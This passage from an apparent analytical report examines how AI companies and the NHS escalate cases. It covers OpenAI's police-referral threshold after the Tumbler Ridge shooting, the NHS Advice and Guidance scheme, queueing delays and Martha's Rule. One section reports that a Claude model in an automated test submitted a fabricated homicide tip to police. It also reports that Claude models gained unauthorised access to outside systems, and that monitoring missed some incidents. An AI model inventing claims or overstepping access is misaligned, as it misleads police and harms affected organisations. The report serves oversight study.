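| Software flags the account | Detected in June 2025 | OpenAI |
| People review it | They consider a ban and a police referral | OpenAI |
| | About a dozen employees debate, and some want to alert the police | Press, partly from unnamed sources |
| | Investigators find a credible threat and recommend a referral | Allegation in lawsuits |
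| Final decision | A ban but no referral, because the case fell below the threshold | OpenAI |
| | Public relations staff overrule the investigators | Allegation, which OpenAI denies |

In every version of events, the first-tier software flagged the account and passed it to people who had the power to refer it. A more sensitive program would not have changed the decision, because the case had already reached the last tier.

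It is less clear what the employees disagreed about. They may have differed over *p*, the probability of an attack, or agreed on the danger but differed over how much danger justifies calling the police. Investigators who have read the chats are best placed to estimate the probability, while a company's leaders can reasonably weigh a user's privacy against public safety. The two judgments are easier to keep separate if the leaders set the threshold in advance and the investigators write down their estimate for a user before anyone discusses the case.

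### The problem with "imminent"

OpenAI's 2025 test required a danger to be both "credible", meaning likely enough to take seriously, and "imminent". Imminence depends on when the danger will come, and the formula has no term for time. A plan that is certain but a year away would fail the test.

Requiring a threat to be imminent before referral makes sense if the first line can keep watching, as a GP does by asking a patient with a cough to come back. A company can also wait if it leaves a suspicious account open and monitors it closely. Once it bans the account, it can no longer gather evidence from it that might justify a later referral. A ban should therefore lower the threshold for telling the police, particularly because a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

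O'Leary wrote that by the time of her letter, OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts to revise its criteria. The new criteria allow for cases where a user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025, so the threshold for referring the same conversations must have changed.

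The company still uses the word "imminent", although the attack came eight months after the ban. Either reviewers now read the word much more loosely, or cases like this one no longer depend on it. Knowing about the attack also makes it easy to promise a referral. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 chats with those of users who never hurt anyone and ask reviewers which they would refer to the police.

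O'Leary also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds of the software that detects possible violence. That may catch other users, but the threshold in June 2025 was already low enough to catch this user.

### The lawsuits and the release of the chats

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. British Columbia's government filed its own suit in California in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the government's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." No court has tested the allegation.

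By November 19 there were 41 lawsuits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI and Altman have asked a federal judge to dismiss all of them. They argue that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police.

The argument over the duty to warn relies on a comparison with medicine. A California precedent requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The law professor Bryan Choi sees a real obstacle for the plaintiffs because, as he told Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after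 Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, a chatbot does not have a therapist's "special relationship" with the user under current law.

The parties have also fought over who may read the conversations, which would help outsiders judge whether the threshold was reasonable.

- **September.** The magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the chats without disclosing its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the records.
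- **October.** OpenAI asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, as reported in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).
- **December.** A California judge ordered the release of the chats, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, dates the ruling to December 3 and the release to December 8. Tactical advice and instructions for making weapons stay sealed, as the plaintiffs had themselves asked.

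Within days, the Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) found dozens of chats that contained role-play or fantasies about mass shootings. The shooter had also used ChatGPT to plan violence, and had kept pressing when it refused a request. The reviewers of June 2025 could judge only what the first account contained, so chats from the months after the ban can't count against them. But if the early chats included planning as well as role-play, OpenAI's finding that it saw no credible planning is harder to defend.

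### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Al-Sibai quotes readers of an earlier Futurism article on OpenAI's referrals who feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse, and the article mentions a man whom police had killed that year during such a crisis. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would stop "swatters" from impersonating someone and typing threats into ChatGPT to send police to that person's home.

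Reviewers may also be unable to estimate *p* well. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Kitson that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns of behaviour across several sessions. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, points out that AI companies, unlike therapists, have no training in judging threats and answer to no licensing body. She also warns that monitoring software could flag members of minority groups more often because of biases in its training data.

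Some of the harm falls on people who are never referred. If users believe that a chatbot may report them, they may stop confiding in it about violent or suicidal thoughts, and some would lose the only place where they talk about them. Reviewers who weigh one case at a time can easily overlook this harm, because it comes from the policy as a whole. The policy could also make attacks harder to detect, because a person planning one may stop talking about it or move to another chatbot.

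Finally, a report may not prevent an attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. After a call from OpenAI, they might have done nothing more, or they might have learned that a person whose guns they had once taken was now describing shootings. OpenAI argues that much of the evidence on what caused the attack is in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

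The formula can take in these objections. If a police report prevents only a share *q* of attacks, a miss costs *q* × *m*, because the rest of the harm would have happened anyway:

*p* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *q* × *m*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one needless police visit in 1,000 leads to a death and that a serious case means one person killed.

| Assumptions | Refer when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
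| A report always prevents the killing | 0.1% |
| A report prevents one killing in 10 | 1% |
| As above, and distress and lost privacy make a needless visit 10 times as costly | 9% |
| As above, but a report prevents only one killing in 100 | 50% |

A high threshold is defensible if needless visits do a great deal of harm and reports rarely prevent anything. Someone who thinks police could stop one attack in ten should accept a threshold much above 1 percent only if they also believe each needless visit does a lot of damage. If the attack could kill eight people, the 9 percent threshold in the third row falls to about 1.2 percent.

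The values of *h* and *q* can also change. A visit from an officer trained in mental health does less harm than a raid, and a report that includes the whole conversation gives the police a better chance of judging it correctly. OpenAI could improve both without deciding whether its old threshold was right. Some people in the debate Kitson describes want independent bodies to assess threats before the police receive any names. Such a body would reduce the harm of a needless referral, and OpenAI could then send it cases too doubtful for the police.

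### Two streams of reports from one company

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal described a meeting at which OpenAI employees pushed for more police referrals while the legal team argued for users' privacy. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to police, according to Inshorts' summary, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. It made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. At that pace, OpenAI makes at least 8,000 child-safety reports for every police referral at the earlier rate.

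Some of the gap comes from how common the two problems are and how easy they are to recognise. Software can match an abusive image against a list of known ones with near certainty, while a threat of violence requires interpretation.

The law explains much of the rest. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and they risk heavy fines if they knowingly fail to. An unnecessary report has almost no downside for the sender. For the company, *m* is therefore large and *h* is close to zero, so the formula gives a threshold close to zero. With threats of violence, the incentives favor a higher threshold, because most of the harm from a miss falls on strangers. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that companies regulate themselves on such threats and that "the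 only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them.

In both streams, the company weighs the consequences for itself, which differ from those for the public. A court ruling that AI companies have a duty to warn would make missed cases more expensive for OpenAI and lead it to lower its threshold, perhaps further than the public would want.

The threshold seems to have moved already. OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, an annual rate of about 800, which is 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. User growth may explain some of the rise, and the two figures may not count exactly the same kinds of case.

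### What over-referral does to the receiver

The formula treats *h* as constant, but a needless referral does more harm when the receiver is already overloaded. Suppose a police unit can investigate 100 reports a day and receives exactly 100, of which 10 are serious. It finds all 10. The senders then lower their threshold and add 100 weaker reports a day, two of them serious. If the unit can't tell strong reports from weak ones, it investigates a random half of the 200 and finds, on average, only six of the 12 serious ones.

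| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 200 |
| Serious cases among them | 10 | 12 |
| Reports investigated | 100 | 100 |
| Serious cases found, on average | 10 | 6 |

The senders miss fewer serious cases, but the system as a whole finds fewer. Once the unit is full, each extra report displaces one already in the queue, so sending it helps only if it is more likely to be serious than the average queued report. The threshold therefore rises from a level set by costs to the share of queued reports that are serious, which is 10 percent in the example.

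Child-safety reporting comes close to this situation. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and passes those it can use to the police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere. Officers said that the volume overwhelmed them, but a deeper problem was that they couldn't rank the reports. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one image. One leads nowhere and the other leads to a man who is abusing a child at home, but an officer can't tell from the text which to open first.

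The study attributes much of this to the companies that send the reports. Many fill in the reporting form poorly and leave out details that would help identify an offender or a victim. Some reports concern images that people share widely as a joke or in outrage, and companies do not always mark them as such. If no employee has looked at a file before the company reports it, American police may need a warrant to open it, and NCMEC may not be able to open it either. Automating reports can therefore take up more police time than it saves the company's reviewers. NCMEC has also struggled to improve its own software quickly, partly because technology companies can pay engineers far more.

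OpenAI's figures fit the pattern of reports that give officers little basis for ranking them. According to OpenAI, its reports in the first half of 2026 covered 126,226 pieces of content, just under one per report. The company may have only a single image, but a report that also described the user's earlier requests, or indicated whether the image showed a real child, would give an officer more information.

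Police referrals for violence are far below this volume. Even 800 a year, spread over many countries, would not overwhelm a national police force. But if every large AI company lowered its threshold at once and sent its reports to the same few contact points, these could quickly receive more than they can handle, and each company would see only its own modest share of the reports.

Senders can avoid much of the damage by helping the receiver rank reports. In the example, if each report carried an honest estimate of its risk, the unit could open the 100 stronger reports first and still find all 10 serious cases. It would take up the weaker ones on quiet days, and they would otherwise take only the time needed to sort them. If a company labelled every report "urgent", the unit would have to choose at random again.

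## Handing a case to specialists and answering in time

A referral can fail even when it was the right decision. The specialist may not understand the first line's question, answer too late or never see the case. England's National Health Service (NHS) has tested this handover on a very large scale through its Advice and Guidance scheme. A safety investigation published in August 2026 describes how it sometimes went wrong.

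### How a GP asks for written advice

Under Advice and Guidance, a GP sends a specialist a written question about a patient before or instead of making a referral. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which studies risks to patients in England, examined the scheme after doctors raised concerns about plans to expand it. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* draws on interviews with GPs, hospital specialists and national bodies, and on searches of incident databases.

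Suppose a GP has a patient whose blood tests suggest an unusual thyroid problem. The request usually goes through five steps:

1. The GP, or an assistant, types the question into the NHS's electronic referral system and attaches information about the patient.
2. Hospital staff pick up the request. Some read it in the same system, while others copy it into the hospital's own records or paste it into an email to the specialist.
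3. A specialist reads it without seeing the patient. A well-written request takes about ten minutes to answer.
4. The specialist sends advice, asks for tests or suggests another service. If the GP agreed to it in advance, the specialist can also turn the request into a referral.
5. The GP acts on the reply and tells the patient.

In this version, the GP chooses between asking for advice and making a referral. The NHS is now moving to a second version, called a *single point of access*, in which both kinds of request go through one digital entry point at the hospital. A specialist team reads each request and decides whether the patient gets an appointment or the GP gets advice. Only urgent referrals for suspected cancer are supposed to stay outside this system. The change makes specialists gatekeepers too, because they can send advice to a GP who has decided that a patient needs an appointment.

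GPs sent about 143,000 requests for advice in April 2022 and 342,000 in March 2026. From 2023 to 2025 they sent more than 8.5 million. In data from May 2026, most requests received a first reply within two working days, but about 15 percent waited more than ten days. If GPs sent as many requests that May as in March, about 51,000 waited that long. NHS England's *Specialist advice and elective single point of access* told GPs to expect a reply within five working days.

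### Benefits and the dispute over compulsion

Most of the clinicians HSSIB interviewed supported the scheme where hospitals and GPs had designed it together and given it enough staff. A GP can get an expert answer in days for a patient who might otherwise wait months for an appointment, and can apply what she learns to later patients with the same problem. The Department of Health and Social Care's *How Advice and Guidance is helping to cut waiting times for patients* (2026) reports 2.2 million requests in the financial year up to November 2025, with about 1.1 million patients treated without joining a hospital waiting list.

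That figure measures avoided referrals, which are not necessarily good outcomes. Hospitals classify a request as "diverted" when they expect their advice to have replaced a referral. In March 2026 they had answered 67 percent of requests and classified 30 percent as diverted. If both are shares of all requests, about 45 percent of answered requests were diverted. That count includes patients who recovered under their GP's care and any who needed the appointment after all.

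GPs mainly complain that they can no longer refer patients when they think it necessary. NHS England replies that it never intended to make Advice and Guidance mandatory. In its letter to GPs, it says that the clinical threshold for referral is unchanged, that there is no national target for diverting patients, and that a GP who is still worried after getting advice should have a clear route to refer. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, wrote in March that the scheme was not "a mandatory hurdle designed to block patients from care".

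HSSIB nevertheless found hospitals that required GPs to seek advice first, including for some suspected skin cancers. The wording of national documents had contributed to this. The GP contract for 2026/27 requires practices to use the scheme before or in place of a planned referral "where clinically appropriate", and no national document defines that phrase. NHS England can therefore be right that it set no such rule, even though some GPs must follow one set by their local hospital. BMA's *HSSIB report into advice and guidance is a ‘tragic vindication’* (2026), a press release from the doctors' union, cites a survey in which GPs said that a quarter of their referrals came back as advice. The union opposes the scheme in its present form and does not give the size of the survey.

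HSSIB recommended a rapid evaluation before the NHS expanded the scheme further. NHS England had already commissioned one and expects to publish it this year, according to Healthcare Management's *Patient harm and delays found in advice and guidance investigation*. The NHS went ahead with the expansion without waiting for the evaluation. A hospital library's news digest, TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Elective Single Point of Access clinical toolkit* (2026), notes that the NHS asked hospitals to have consultants lead the review of all requests for advice and all planned referrals, except urgent ones for suspected cancer, in ten specialties by October 2026. The first practical guide for hospitals came out on November 20.

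### Three patients and three faults

HSSIB describes three cases in which a handover went wrong.

A man with epilepsy saw his GP after repeated seizures, and the GP asked a neurology team for advice. A month later nobody had answered, so the GP sent an urgent referral. That went unanswered for more than six weeks, and the man died after a seizure at home. The coroner noted several factors in his care, including both delays. The fault was that either request could go unanswered without anyone at the hospital having to act.

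Another GP suspected that a patient had skin cancer and referred the patient several times. The local rules sent each referral through Advice and Guidance, where a specialist looked at a photograph and replied with advice instead of the examination the GP had asked for. More than six months after the first referral, a specialist saw the patient and diagnosed melanoma, which was by then more advanced. The specialists had replied each time, but repeating the request did not change who decided or what they looked at.

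The last patient had blood in the urine. The GP asked urologists for advice, and they turned the request into a referral. The clinic then decided that the GP should do more tests first and refer the patient again if necessary. While processing this decision, the hospital accidentally cancelled the referral and told neither the GP nor the patient. Six months later the patient sought help again and turned out to have cancer of the womb, which required major surgery. The GP could reasonably believe that the hospital was still handling the case when it no longer had an open referral.

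It is unclear how common such failures are, and HSSIB concluded that it could not determine the extent of the risk. Its investigators searched the NHS's main incident database for the same three years and found 63 reports that mentioned the scheme. In 25 of them, the scheme may have contributed to actual or potential physical harm. That would be about three reports per million of the 8.5 million requests, but the figure is almost certainly far too low. Hospitals and mental health services filed all 25 reports, although several concerned problems that GPs had raised. GPs find the database hard to use, and many of the cases they described to investigators were not in it. The database also has no category for the scheme, so investigators had to search the free text for its name.

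An AI company would have the same problem if it judged its handovers by how often reviewers complained. Few complaints could mean that investigators answer well or that reviewers have stopped expecting an answer.

### What an AI handover should contain

The faults in the English scheme suggest five requirements for a reviewer who passes a case to an investigator.

Reviewers should state their question when they hand a case to an investigator. HSSIB saw requests that ranged from one short line to a patient's entire record, and specialists sometimes couldn't tell what the GP wanted to know. A reviewer who writes only "Possible violence, please review" creates the same problem. The investigator needs to know whether the reviewer wants an opinion on the user's intent, a decision about a ban or a police referral. The reply should answer that question. If a reviewer asks for a full investigation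 and receives only general advice, the company should record that as a refusal, so that it can see when one reviewer has been refused three times about the same user.

Specialists also worried about giving advice based on someone else's assessment, often without access to the patient's full history. An AI investigator needs the whole conversation, earlier flags on the account and any linked accounts. The conversation should include the model's replies, because a message like "tell me more about the second one" can't be understood without them. The reviewer should point to the passages that caused concern and give access to the rest. Sharing this much context means more strangers read more of a user's private messages, which is a reason to record who opens them and to limit access to cases that a reviewer has already found worrying.

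NHS England promised GPs a reply from a named consultant, though its technical guidance describes review by a wider team led by a consultant. Some GPs assumed that every reply came from a consultant and were anxious to learn that junior doctors had written some of them. At an AI company, the reviewer should likewise be able to see whether an investigator or a program wrote the reply. The safest rule is that the reviewer remains responsible for the case until a particular investigator accepts it, so that someone is always responsible for it.

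The reply should also state what would reopen the case. GPs complained of being told to "treat and re-refer" without learning how long to treat or how ill the patient had to become, and "no action for now" leaves a reviewer in the same position. AI companies could do better than hospitals at noticing when a case should reopen. A GP has to rely on the patient to come back, but if an investigator writes that a case should reopen when the user searches for the victim's address again, software can watch for that and alert the same investigator.

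The NHS system did not reliably alert GPs when a reply arrived or a hospital declined a referral. Some GPs sent themselves reminders, and some practices kept separate spreadsheets. An AI company can give every case a number, a status and a deadline, and send the case to a manager if nobody accepts it in time. Ordinary customer-service software can do this within one company. Tracking is harder when a company sends a case to the police, because the two share no system and the police may have legal reasons not to reply.

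The hypothetical user from the start of this report, who asked ChatGPT for a former colleague's address and then about knives, could arrive on an investigator's screen like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does he intend to harm her, and is a police referral justified? |
| Reason for concern | Four questions about her address in three weeks, and one about knives yesterday |
| Context | All his conversations with the replies, with five passages marked; the reviewer has read only the last month |
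| Owner | The reviewer, until a named investigator accepts |
| Deadline | Today at 4 p.m., then the duty manager |
| Investigator's reply | No referral yet; reopen if he looks for her again, mentions a date or opens another account |

The note that the reviewer has read only one month tells the investigator where to look for something the reviewer may have missed.

### Trials of forms and written consultation

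HSSIB recommended standard templates for requests and replies, while recognising that templates alone would not remove the risk. Some specialties already had reply templates, but clinicians didn't always know about them, and the referral system did not include them.

Trials support referral forms as part of a larger change. Akbari and colleagues (2008), in the Cochrane review *Interventions to improve outpatient referrals from primary care to secondary care*, found that sending GPs guidelines did not by itself improve referrals. Guidelines that came with a structured referral sheet, which asks for particular facts about the patient, improved them in four of five studies. The review cannot fully separate the effect of the sheet from that of the guidelines, but a likely explanation is that the sheet puts the guidelines in front of a GP at the moment of referral.

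Jiwa and colleagues (2006, *Implementing referral guidelines*) tested an electronic form for bowel symptoms in English general practices. GPs with the form documented their assessments better, but the share of their referred patients who had serious bowel disease did not rise. An AI company that introduces a referral form should therefore expect investigators to understand cases faster, but should not count on reviewers to send them a higher share of serious cases.

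In *Electronic Consultations to Improve the Primary Care-Specialty Care Interface for Cardiology in the Medically Underserved*, Olayiwola and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 36 primary care clinicians at a Connecticut health centre to consult heart specialists electronically or to refer patients as usual. A specialist reviewed the electronic requests after a median of five days, compared with 24 days for a visit, and settled 69 percent of them without seeing the patient. Patients in the electronic group also made fewer emergency visits for heart problems over the next six months.

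The trial was small and limited to one organisation, which ran the new process carefully. Its cardiologists could ask to see a patient whenever the written information was not enough. The patient with melanoma needed to be seen in person too, but that did not happen until months later. The equivalent for AI cases is an investigator who can open the account and look for more evidence instead of judging only the excerpt a reviewer sent.

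### Why queues grow suddenly

Even a perfect handover fails if nobody has time to read it. The delays in Advice and Guidance are partly due to staffing. At ten minutes each, the requests from March 2026 would take about 57,000 hours to answer, a month's full-time work for roughly 350 specialists. HSSIB cites a Royal College of Physicians survey in which 80 percent of respondents gave such advice. About half of those had no time scheduled for it, and only about a quarter had scheduled time they considered adequate.

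Managers often expect waiting times to rise in proportion to the work, so that 8 percent more cases would mean waits about 8 percent longer. Near full capacity the increase is much larger. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day, people received about 1,085 cases a day. Suppose the reviewers can read 1,200. They have spare capacity of almost 10 percent, but a queue still forms, because cases arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer than others. The simplest queueing model assumes that arrivals and reading times vary at random and treats the team as one very fast reader. If *u* is the share of capacity in use, then

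average number of cases waiting = *u*² ÷ (1 − *u*)

At 1,085 cases a day, *u* is 0.904 and about 8.5 cases are waiting on average. If the number of cases rises by 8 percent to 1,172 a day, *u* rises to 0.977 and the average queue grows to about 41 cases.

| Cases a day | Capacity in use | Average queue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 1,085 | 90% | 8.5 | 11 minutes |
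| 1,172 | 98% | 41 | 50 minutes |
| 1,190 | 99% | 118 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 1,200 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

This happens because spare capacity falls from 115 cases a day to 28. Reviewers clear chance clusters of cases during quieter periods, and there are few quieter periods at 1,172 cases a day. They also can't save an idle hour on Monday for Tuesday.

The extra 87 cases could come from poor handovers rather than more dangerous users. If reviewers had to read 8 percent of cases a second time because the first handover left something out, they would have the same workload of 1,172. Poor handovers can therefore delay every case in the queue, including the well-prepared ones.

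OpenAI aims to have people review the more serious alerts about its own internal agents within 30 minutes. In this example, the average wait would be within that limit at 1,085 cases a day but over it at 1,172.

The model underestimates a real team's delays for two reasons. It assumes that reviewers work around the clock, but a case that arrives after the last shift waits until morning. It also assumes that cases arrive independently, but a notorious crime can set off a wave of imitations and jokes. If one bad day leaves 400 cases unread, a team with room for 115 extra cases a day clears them in about three and a half days. A team with room for only 28 needs about two weeks, and a second wave may arrive before then.

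Reading urgent cases first can help more than hiring reviewers. Suppose 100 of the 1,172 daily cases are urgent and reviewers always take those first. In the same model, an urgent case waits a little over a minute on average, while the average wait for the others rises from 50 minutes to 55. This removes most of the danger of a long queue, provided the first line can tell which cases are urgent.

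Ranking cases by type of request can delay urgent ones. HSSIB heard that specialists who handled both referrals and requests for advice sometimes put referrals first because they assumed referrals were more urgent. A patient with repeated seizures could then wait behind routine referrals because the GP had used the wrong type of form. A reviewer who marks a threat as "advice only" could cause a similar delay. The urgency rating should therefore depend on the possible harm and never on the type of request.

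### When an extra step adds work

Hospitals and companies often respond to a long queue by adding a step in front of it. *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell et al., 2014) describes the ESTEEM trial, which tested whether this saves work. The trial randomly assigned 42 British general practices to one of three ways of handling requests for same-day appointments: a GP phoned each patient first, a nurse did so with the help of software, or the practice carried on as usual.

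| Who handled the request first | Average contacts per patient over 28 days |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 1.91 |
| GP by telephone | 2.65 |
| Nurse by telephone | 2.81 |

Telephone triage raised the number of contacts by about a third when a GP did it and by nearly half when a nurse did. Nearly every triaged patient received a call, so a rise of less than one contact per patient suggests that some calls replaced a visit, but too few to offset the added calls. Costs were similar in all three groups, at roughly £75 per patient, because calls are cheaper than visits. Triage shifted work between types of contact and between staff without reducing it overall.

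The result applies to human reviewers who work between the screening software and the investigators, but it matters little for the software itself, which screens messages in almost no time. Under the earlier rule for gatekeepers, and leaving aside the harm from mistakes, reviewers save time only if the share of cases they settle exceeds their time per case divided by the investigators' time per case. Reviewers who spend five minutes on cases that would take an investigator an hour need to settle more than one in 12. If they spend ten minutes on cases that an investigator could finish in 15, they need to settle more than two in three, and the company might do better to send those cases straight to the investigators.

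HSSIB heard that something similar may be happening with Advice and Guidance, because answering requests takes specialists away from their clinics and some patients go to emergency departments while their GP waits for a reply. It did not measure either effect. Investigators can also shift work to reviewers, rather than reduce it, when they send cases back with extra tasks. GPs objected to orders for tests they were not equipped to carry out or interpret, and a reviewer told to "keep an eye on this user" may similarly lack the time or tools.

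### A false tip that took 81 days to report

AI companies publish almost nothing about how long cases wait between tiers, but dates are available for one incident. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders to claim it might have information about a real killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7.

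Claude was in an automated test in which it invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told it never to create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

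Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives September 28 as the date Anthropic found the tip in its test logs, so the delay can be divided into two parts.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| From the tip to its discovery by Anthropic | 72 |
| From the discovery to the call to the police | 9 |
| Total | 81 |

Almost 90 percent of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a case to hand over. Even an instant handover would have left the police uninformed for 72 days. Legal deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident don't count that earlier period, and the remaining nine days would have met even a 15-day limit. A company measuring its response time should therefore count from the event as well as from the first alert.

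The nine days are harder to judge. Anthropic was examining several kinds of unintended action at the time, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic may have spent some of that time checking what had happened. But police can investigate a false tip in a murder case at any moment, and Anthropic could have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

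The delay did little damage because the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in this. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have set an investigation back by weeks and raised a family's hopes. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal. It has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

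A second case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and disclosed them on July 30. To disclose quickly, it had an AI agent search for the relevant records, and the agent missed a set that included the fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff noticed the missing records in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR.

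Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. This full search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The case also shows why a quick search and a full search need separate deadlines. The quick search let Anthropic warn three affected parties weeks earlier than the full search would have, but the fourth had to wait until someone discovered that the quick search was incomplete.

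## Bypassing the first line and auditing what it dismissed

Every tier dismisses some cases that it should have escalated, and normally nobody looks at them again. A bypass route lets someone who disagrees with a dismissal get a second opinion. An audit of dismissed cases can also find mistakes that nobody complained about. English hospitals have more experience with bypass routes, but AI companies are better placed to audit because they can reread exactly what the first line saw, if they have kept the conversation.

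### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021 after developing sepsis in hospital while being treated for a pancreatic injury from a fall off her bike. Her family had said she was getting worse, but staff did not respond. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in 2024, has three parts:

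- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.
- Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are not responding to a patient's decline can ask a different team for a review, at any hour.
- Patients, families and carers can call for the same review themselves.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. About a third concerned acute deterioration, meaning the patient was quickly getting worse.

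| Caller | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

After 574 of the calls, or about one in 23, the hospital moved the patient to more intensive care or brought in specialists. Another 1,930 calls led to other changes in treatment, such as antibiotics or a scan, and 1,832 of the deterioration calls led only to advice. Many of the remaining calls were still useful, as more than a third raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed test, and a similar number reported poor communication.

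Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) gives a newer total of more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. The government extended the rule to maternity services in June, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced. Accident and emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028. A pilot in seven hospital groups produced 69 calls in about six months and needed no additional clinical staff.

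*Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from around the world and found that hospital staff often expected a bypass route to overwhelm the experts, but few calls came after it opened. Calls are also rare in England, where hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month. The 1,180 calls in March 2026 amount to one for every 1,270 admissions, or about five per hospital site.

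### What the call figures cannot show

Nobody knows how many of the 574 patients would have reached intensive care or a specialist anyway, perhaps a few hours later. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar patients in hospitals without the rule. The answer affects how worthwhile the calls appear. By the formula for referral thresholds, a review with a one-in-23 chance of leading to a transfer is worthwhile if a missed transfer does at least 22 times as much harm as a needless review. If half of those patients would have been transferred in time without a call, a missed transfer has to do about 45 times as much harm.

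Another of NHS England's figures is easy to misread. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 81 percent of these, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69 percent of those patients then had a transfer or another change in treatment.

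Staff usually act when a score is high, which leaves the family no reason to call, so most calls are about patients with low scores. The 81 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of deteriorating patients that the score misses. The calls do find patients whom the score alone would not have flagged, but some of those patients' doctors may have been about to act on their own judgement. NHS England warns against using the data to compare methods of escalation.

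A three-year national study funded by NIHR, a public research funder, should give better answers. According to NIHR's page *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, the researchers will track deaths, intensive care admissions and other outcomes at all 221 sites. Because 143 sites started in 2024 and most of the others in 2025, the later group can serve as a rough comparison for the earlier one.

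### Who uses a bypass route

Calls from staff were two to three times as likely to concern acute deterioration as calls from families or patients. If the NHS had opened the route only to staff, the share of calls that concerned acute deterioration would have risen from 32 to 60 percent, but the review teams would have heard about only 1,153 of the 4,336 cases. A company that judged its bypass route by this share could therefore close it to the people who report most of the serious cases.

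The staff calls also suggest that being clinically trained is not enough to make a colleague listen. Martha's parents, quoted in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*, see the calls as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect hospital care every day.

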